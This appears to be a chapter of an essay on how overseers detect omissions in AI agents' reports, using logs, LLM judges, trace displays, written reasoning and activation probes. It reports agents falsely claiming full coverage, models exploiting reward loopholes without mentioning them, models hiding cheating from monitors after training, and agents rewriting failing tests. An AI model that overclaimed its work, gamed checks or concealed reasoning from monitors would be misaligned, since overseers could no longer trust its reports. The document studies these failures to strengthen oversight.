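A small calculation shows how reliable the agent would have to be for its word to suffice. In OverclaimBench, 67.9% of reviews were incomplete. Suppose an agent with that record always says yes after a complete review, and let $f$ be the share of its incomplete reviews after which it also says yes. The chance that a yes is true is

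$$\frac{0.321}{0.321 + 0.679f}$$

For this to reach 95%, $f$ can be no higher than about 2.5%. The agents in the benchmark falsely claimed full coverage in 52.8% of their incomplete reviews. They made these claims in their reports, and a pointed follow-up question might produce more honest answers. But the rate would have to fall to about a twentieth of that level before an overseer could safely accept a yes without checking further.

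Even an honest and accurate readback exchange doesn't establish what happens afterwards. In October 2009, a controller told the crew of Northwest Airlines flight 188 to change radio frequency. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the first officer read back the correct frequency, but the crew never made contact on it. Controllers in the next two sectors were changing shifts, and nobody told the incoming controllers about the communication problem. The readback worked as intended but could not have caught either failure. Controllers can also use radar, which shows where an aircraft is going regardless of what its crew has said. For a similar check in the file review, the overseer would need the log of which files the agent opened.

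## Checking the report against an independent record

The overseer needs to compare the report with the log because she can't tell from the report alone whether anything is missing. An incomplete report can be clear, consistent and true in every line, just like a complete one.

Overseers can check a report against four kinds of record, two of which come from the model itself. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and every model produces activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text.

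| Record | Omission it can expose | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Source text, such as files or a transcript | A fact that belongs in the report | Whether the agent read it |
| Log of actions | Files the agent never opened, tests that failed | Whether the agent understood what it opened |
| Written reasoning | A fault the agent noted and then left out | Anything the agent didn't write down |
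| Activations | Signs that the model is withholding something | A fault the model never recognised |

Some of the four records are more independent of the agent than others. The files existed before it started work, and the software around the agent keeps the log. The agent writes its own reasoning, so that record can have gaps for the same reasons as the report. Any of the four may also lack the fact that matters. If the payment service takes a password from a setting on the live server, neither the 40 files nor the log will show it.

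### Comparing the report with the log

In the file review, the comparison needs no judgement. A program can take the list of 40 files in the directory, remove the 27 that appear in the log, and print the names of the other 13 in under a second.

Making sure that the log measures the right thing is harder. An agent can list a folder or run a search without seeing any of a file's content, so OverclaimBench required a line from the file itself as evidence that the agent had read it. Smyth and colleagues also had to collect the records of subagents, which command-line tools store in different ways. An overseer who checked only the main agent's log could conclude that no agent had opened a file that a subagent had read in full.

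A log of this kind is little help in checking a clinical note. The AI scribe receives the whole transcript, so the log would show nothing unopened. To find which facts the note omits, someone has to compare the meaning of the note with that of the transcript.

### Why machine judges miss omissions

A clinician who reread every transcript would lose the time the scribe saved. Companies therefore use a second language model, called an LLM judge, to check the note against the transcript and flag problems. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues tested whether such judges can detect omissions.

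The researchers needed notes with known errors. For each consultation, they had a model list the facts in the transcript, and they corrected the note until it contained those facts. They then made a copy with one planted error. This produced 500 pairs of notes, 298 with a fact removed and 202 with something added or altered. Removing a fact was difficult because nearly a third of the facts in the notes appeared in more than one place. When the researchers tried to delete every trace of a fact, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks.

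The eight basic judges covered every combination of three choices: whether the judge was told to look only for unsupported statements or also for missing information, whether it gave a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it was asked once or eight times. The main measure was how often a judge scored the flawed note below the matching clean note, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 0.5.

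The eight judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Two of the designs had the same gap when the researchers replaced the judge with a Gemini model, which scored about 0.95 on added or altered content and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions.

In practice, a judge has to decide about a single note, without a complete version of the same note to compare it with. Most of the designs flagged few notes, whether or not they had an omission. The two that gave a yes-or-no verdict on completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of those without one.

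Changing the instructions did not solve the problem. The researchers' own commercial judge had a prompt containing the line "omissions are NOT errors". When they deleted the line, the share of omissions it caught fell from 16.4% to 13.1%. An explicit instruction to report omissions raised the share to 25.6%, but the judge still flagged 12.1% of clean notes. An automated search for better prompts found some that seemed to help, but the gains disappeared on notes the search had not used. Giving a plain judge more room to reason raised its score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67 on one subset, but it still performed much worse on omissions than on added content.

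Fox and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that an omission leaves no sentence to check against the transcript. This problem may affect machine judges more than people, since the physicians who reviewed drafted patient messages caught both kinds of error about equally often.

### The same weakness in simpler texts

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in a much easier task. They gave 14 language models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked for the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and sets of code changes. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of missing lines a model found with the share of its answers that were correct.

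Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning had the best average, 71.2%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning averaged 69.6%. No model scored above 40.0% on the code changes. When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism these models use to relate each piece of text to the others. A model can't attend to a deleted line as it can to an inserted one, because nothing is left in its place. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average without reasoning rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and two weaker models also improved greatly. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the markers also showed where lines were missing and how many there were. An entry marked "not checked"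 on a reporting form helps a reader in much the same way.

Models did worse when fewer lines were missing. The researchers think this is because a run of consecutive missing lines is easier to reproduce than several isolated ones. If the pattern holds for reports, a checker would have the most trouble with a report that is complete except for one fact.

These scores come from early 2025 models, and newer ones may do much better at finding deleted lines. The 2026 results on clinical notes suggest that the difficulty remains, though the judge there has a harder task because it must recognise reworded facts and never sees the complete note. Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program could solve all their tasks. An overseer who needs to compare two lists or two versions of a file should use such a program, and use language models only to compare meaning.

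Some checks fall between the two. In *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries* (2025), Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues describe a method that represents each word as a point in space, with words of similar meaning close together. For a word $x$ in the source, it computes how densely the summary's $n$ words $x_i$ cluster around that point:

$$\hat{f}_h(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_h(x - x_i)$$

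Here $K_h$ is a bell-shaped curve of width $h$, which gives more weight to words closer in meaning to $x$. A low value means the summary contains nothing close in meaning to $x$. If the source mentions a "hepatectomy" and an "infection" and the summary mentions only "surgery", both words get low values and the program can show them to the reader.

The method found 88% of the summaries with omissions, and 93% of its flags were correct. Judges based on GPT-4 found 99%, but only 68% of their flags were correct. Since half the summaries were complete, those judges must have flagged nearly half of the complete ones. However, the test was easy. To create the omissions, Oukelmoun and colleagues removed about half of each report's sentences before having a model summarise it, and surgeons who labelled a sample were right 95% of the time. A method that compares words would also probably miss the omission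 of "no" from "no infection".

### Listing the facts and checking each one

Fox and colleagues got better results from language models by replacing the open question with many presence checks, each a closed question about one named item. Their main system works in four steps.

1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the facts that matter clinically. It finds about 39 per consultation.
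2. A second pass removes duplicates and unsupported facts and grades the importance of the rest.
3. A model checks the note for each fact and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent.
4. The system flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

For the patient with the penicillin allergy, the question in the third step would be whether the note records that penicillin gave him hives and swollen lips. The model can answer this by searching the note for that specific fact.

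This system flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission (72 of 293) and 2.7% of the clean notes (3 of 112). A second method put the same procedure into a single prompt, written by an automated search, and gave the model enough room to carry it out. It flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the clean ones. The first method caught 39.7% of the omissions graded critical, and the second caught 58.9%.

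The first method identifies the missing fact and costs about 45 cents a note. The second costs less than 5 cents but returns only a score, so a clinician who sees a low score has to reread the note to find out why.

In a further test, the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, and its result on omissions rose only from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact in a similar list raised it to 0.79. Averaging those verdicts loses most of the benefit, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes the average. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%.

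#### Deciding which facts matter

The number of false alarms depends on the list. A cruder version with about 62 facts per consultation flagged 98.7% of clean notes, because no reasonable note contains every one of those facts. When Fox and colleagues extended their own rule from critical facts to less important ones, it caught 59.0% of the omissions but flagged 35.7% of the clean notes. The method therefore still depends on someone judging how important each fact is. A physician on the team regraded ten of the facts that had triggered flags and considered all ten clinically material, but at first agreed that only one was critical.

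The list can also have omissions. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well models list acceptable answers with how well they judge answers given to them. On one set of problems, with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 scored 0.93 at judging and 0.67 at listing, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.96 and 0.88. Listing facts from a transcript appears to be easier, since the transcript contains all of them. Fox and colleagues tested their extraction on 30 consultations for which people had already written down the facts. It recovered 646 of 650 facts, excluding three consultations whose lists had failed a quality check.

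#### What an unflagged note means

Most omissions still go undetected. Suppose 154 out of 1,000 notes have an omission, the 15.4% rate found in the researchers' survey of commercial scribes. At the benchmark rates, the first method would flag 38 of these and 23 complete notes. Of the 939 notes without a flag, 116 would still have an omission, or 12.4%. In this example, the lack of a flag lowers the chance of an omission by only three percentage points.

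Both methods almost always miss the removal of a fact's main statement when the note fully restates the fact elsewhere. The researchers made this kind of omission in 57 of the test pairs. The first method flagged none of these notes and the second flagged four. Although such a note still contains the fact, the omission can matter because the surviving statement is usually under a different heading, as it was in 55 of the 61 pairs of this kind in the whole collection. If an allergy appears only in the reasoning about which antibiotic to choose, a doctor who looks at the allergy section will miss it. These are still the least harmful omissions in the set, because someone who reads the whole note will often find the fact. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately but have not tried this.

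#### Results on real notes

The benchmark rates did not carry over to notes from commercial scribes. On 261 such notes, the first method flagged 51.7% of those with a verified omission and 22.4% of those that an earlier review had cleared. The second flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of the cleared notes that were flagged may contain real omissions that the strict earlier review did not uphold. With a stricter threshold, the second method flagged 32.2% of the notes with an omission and 5.2% of the cleared ones, so anyone who adopts it would have to set the threshold using their own notes.

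The researchers designed the first method themselves, and their company, Composo, sells evaluation tools. A physician who was also an author reviewed ten notes on which that method and the best ordinary judge disagreed. Without knowing which had produced each verdict, the physician agreed with the method every time. No outside clinician has repeated the review.

The first method also does badly on added or altered content, where it scored 0.66, because an invented finding doesn't remove any listed fact from the note. A clinic that used it would need a separate check for these errors.

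### What people catch when they can see the agent's steps

An overseer can also look at the record directly. Many agents display a trace, a running account of their steps with explanations and screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how people use such traces to find errors. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent was Magentic-UI, which carries out tasks in a web browser.

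In the first study, participants used the agent's normal display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent estimated the child's price because it couldn't find it, and only three participants noticed. Another task was to collect every tuna appetiser on a recipe site. Five of ten attempts failed, mostly because the agent did not scroll down to a section whose heading was visible. Evidence of the gap was on the screen, but participants found the trace long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

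The second study compared three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized that it was wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the checklist. They took longest with the checklist, about nine minutes on these tasks. The displays came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

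Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. This is a poor test for omissions, since a process can look reasonable and still leave out the step that mattered. One participant favoured the checklist because it showed what the agent could not find, which the other two displays did not.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the checklist to the full trace and linked each item to the relevant evidence. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the old one, a difference that could easily be chance. They caught errors faster with the new display, averaging 230 seconds instead of 271, but were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). With so few participants, the true effect on confidence could be anywhere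 from negligible to very large.

The extra confidence may have come from the green ticks beside completed requirements. The researchers had set these by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent falsely claimed in its trace to have met a requirement, the display still showed a tick. Because a checklist based on the agent's claims is not an independent record, the tick beside "all files opened" in the file review should depend on the log.

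One participant said they could check individual facts but not whether the agent had searched everywhere it should have. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recommend that displays also show what the agent did not do, such as the paths it abandoned. For example, a program could use the log to add a line at the top of the display reading "13 files not opened". Such a line seems likely to help, but none of the three studies tested it.

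### What written reasoning leaves out

If the agent recognised a fault and decided not to report it, its written reasoning may contain the evidence. An overseer who searches the reasoning for "password" might find a note about a stored password that the report left out. But the search can only find what the agent wrote down, and models often leave things that influenced them out of their written reasoning.

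In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' written reasoning mentions a hint that changed their answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so honest reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

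The researchers also trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned full marks for wrong answers. The models learned to use the loophole almost every time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Later work suggests that a model's written reasoning is more informative when a task is difficult. A model can follow a simple hint without mentioning it. In "When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors" (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that a plan is harder to hide when the model has to work it out in writing. They found that models needed considerable help, such as detailed instructions on what to conceal, to get such plans past a monitor.

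An agent can skip 13 files without planning to, so its reasoning may never mention them. Hiding a failed test by rewriting it takes more planning, so an agent that does this is more likely to leave traces in its reasoning. An overseer can detect both from the log, which has no entries for opening the 13 files and includes the edit to the test.

Training can also make the reasoning less useful as a record. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote about it. Developers who want to check reports against the reasoning therefore have a reason not to reward or penalise what it contains. Overseers may not have access to the full reasoning, because some products show users only a summary, which can itself omit information.

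### Evidence from activations

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, might reveal something that appears in neither the report nor the reasoning. The simplest tool is a linear probe. Researchers record a model's activations while it answers some questions honestly and others dishonestly, and then look for a pattern that separates the two. For a list of activations $h$, the probe computes

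$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from those examples. A high score $s$ means that the activations resemble those of the dishonest answers.

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B in "Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes" (2025). In one test, which is close to a deceptive omission, the model plays a stock trader who acts on an illegal tip and then conceals this from a manager. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe detected between 95% and 99% of the deceptive responses across their tests. However, the researchers judged that such probes were not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

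A probe of this kind can alert the overseer to a problem with a report, but it doesn't identify the missing fact. To show that a model left out information it had, researchers would need to find a representation of that information in the model while it was writing the report. If the information were about a password, though, the representation could mean only that the word "password" had appeared recently in the model's input. A stronger test would be to alter the representation and see whether the report changed. A change would connect the representation to the decision to leave the information out.

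Activations can help detect only one of the four causes of a blank, which is that the agent recognised a problem but didn't report it. If the agent never opened a file, it has no representation of a fault in that file. If it read the faulty code and took it for normal code, a probe for dishonesty has nothing to detect. Overseers who use a commercial model usually can't inspect its activations, so for now this check is mostly available to developers and to researchers who work with open-weight models.

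### How much of the record to read

Suppose the overseer needs 15 minutes to read a file properly. Reading all 40 would take ten hours, and she would have done the agent's job herself. Reading five would take 75 minutes. If she picks them at random, the chance that they include at least one of the 13 unopened files is the 88% given earlier:

$$1 - \frac{\binom{27}{5}}{\binom{40}{5}} \approx 0.88$$

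The fraction is the chance that all five come from the 27 opened files. The last column of the table gives the chance that the sample includes one particular file, such as the only one with a serious fault.

| Files read | Time | Chance of including an unopened file | Chance of including one particular file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | 33% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 45 minutes | 70% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 1 hour 15 minutes | 88% | 12.5% |
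| 10 | 2 hours 30 minutes | 99% | 25% |
| 40 | 10 hours | 100% | 100% |

A small sample is therefore likely to include part of a large gap but likely to miss a single fault or a small gap. If the agent had skipped only two files, a sample of five would include one of them 24% of the time.

Even if her sample includes an unopened file, she may not discover that the agent didn't open it. The file looks the same either way, so she needs the log to tell, unless she happens to find a fault the agent didn't report. If she has the log, she can find all 13 unopened files without sampling by comparing the two lists.

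She can then focus her reading on the 13 unopened files, which by the rough estimates given earlier would contain about three quarters of the remaining problems. Reading them would take her 3 hours 15 minutes. Five files picked at random from all 38 blank ones would cover only 13% of those problems. Sending the agent back to open the 13 files would take less of her time than reading them herself.

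Sampling is more useful for checking how well the agent read the files it did open, which she can't learn from the log. She could pick five at random from the 25 opened files for which it reported no fault, and look for one. Finding none would be only modest reassurance, because if the agent had missed faults in five of the 25, she would still pick five clean files 29% of the time. She may do better to choose the files where a missed fault would do the most harm, such as those that handle refunds, although she would then learn less about the rest.
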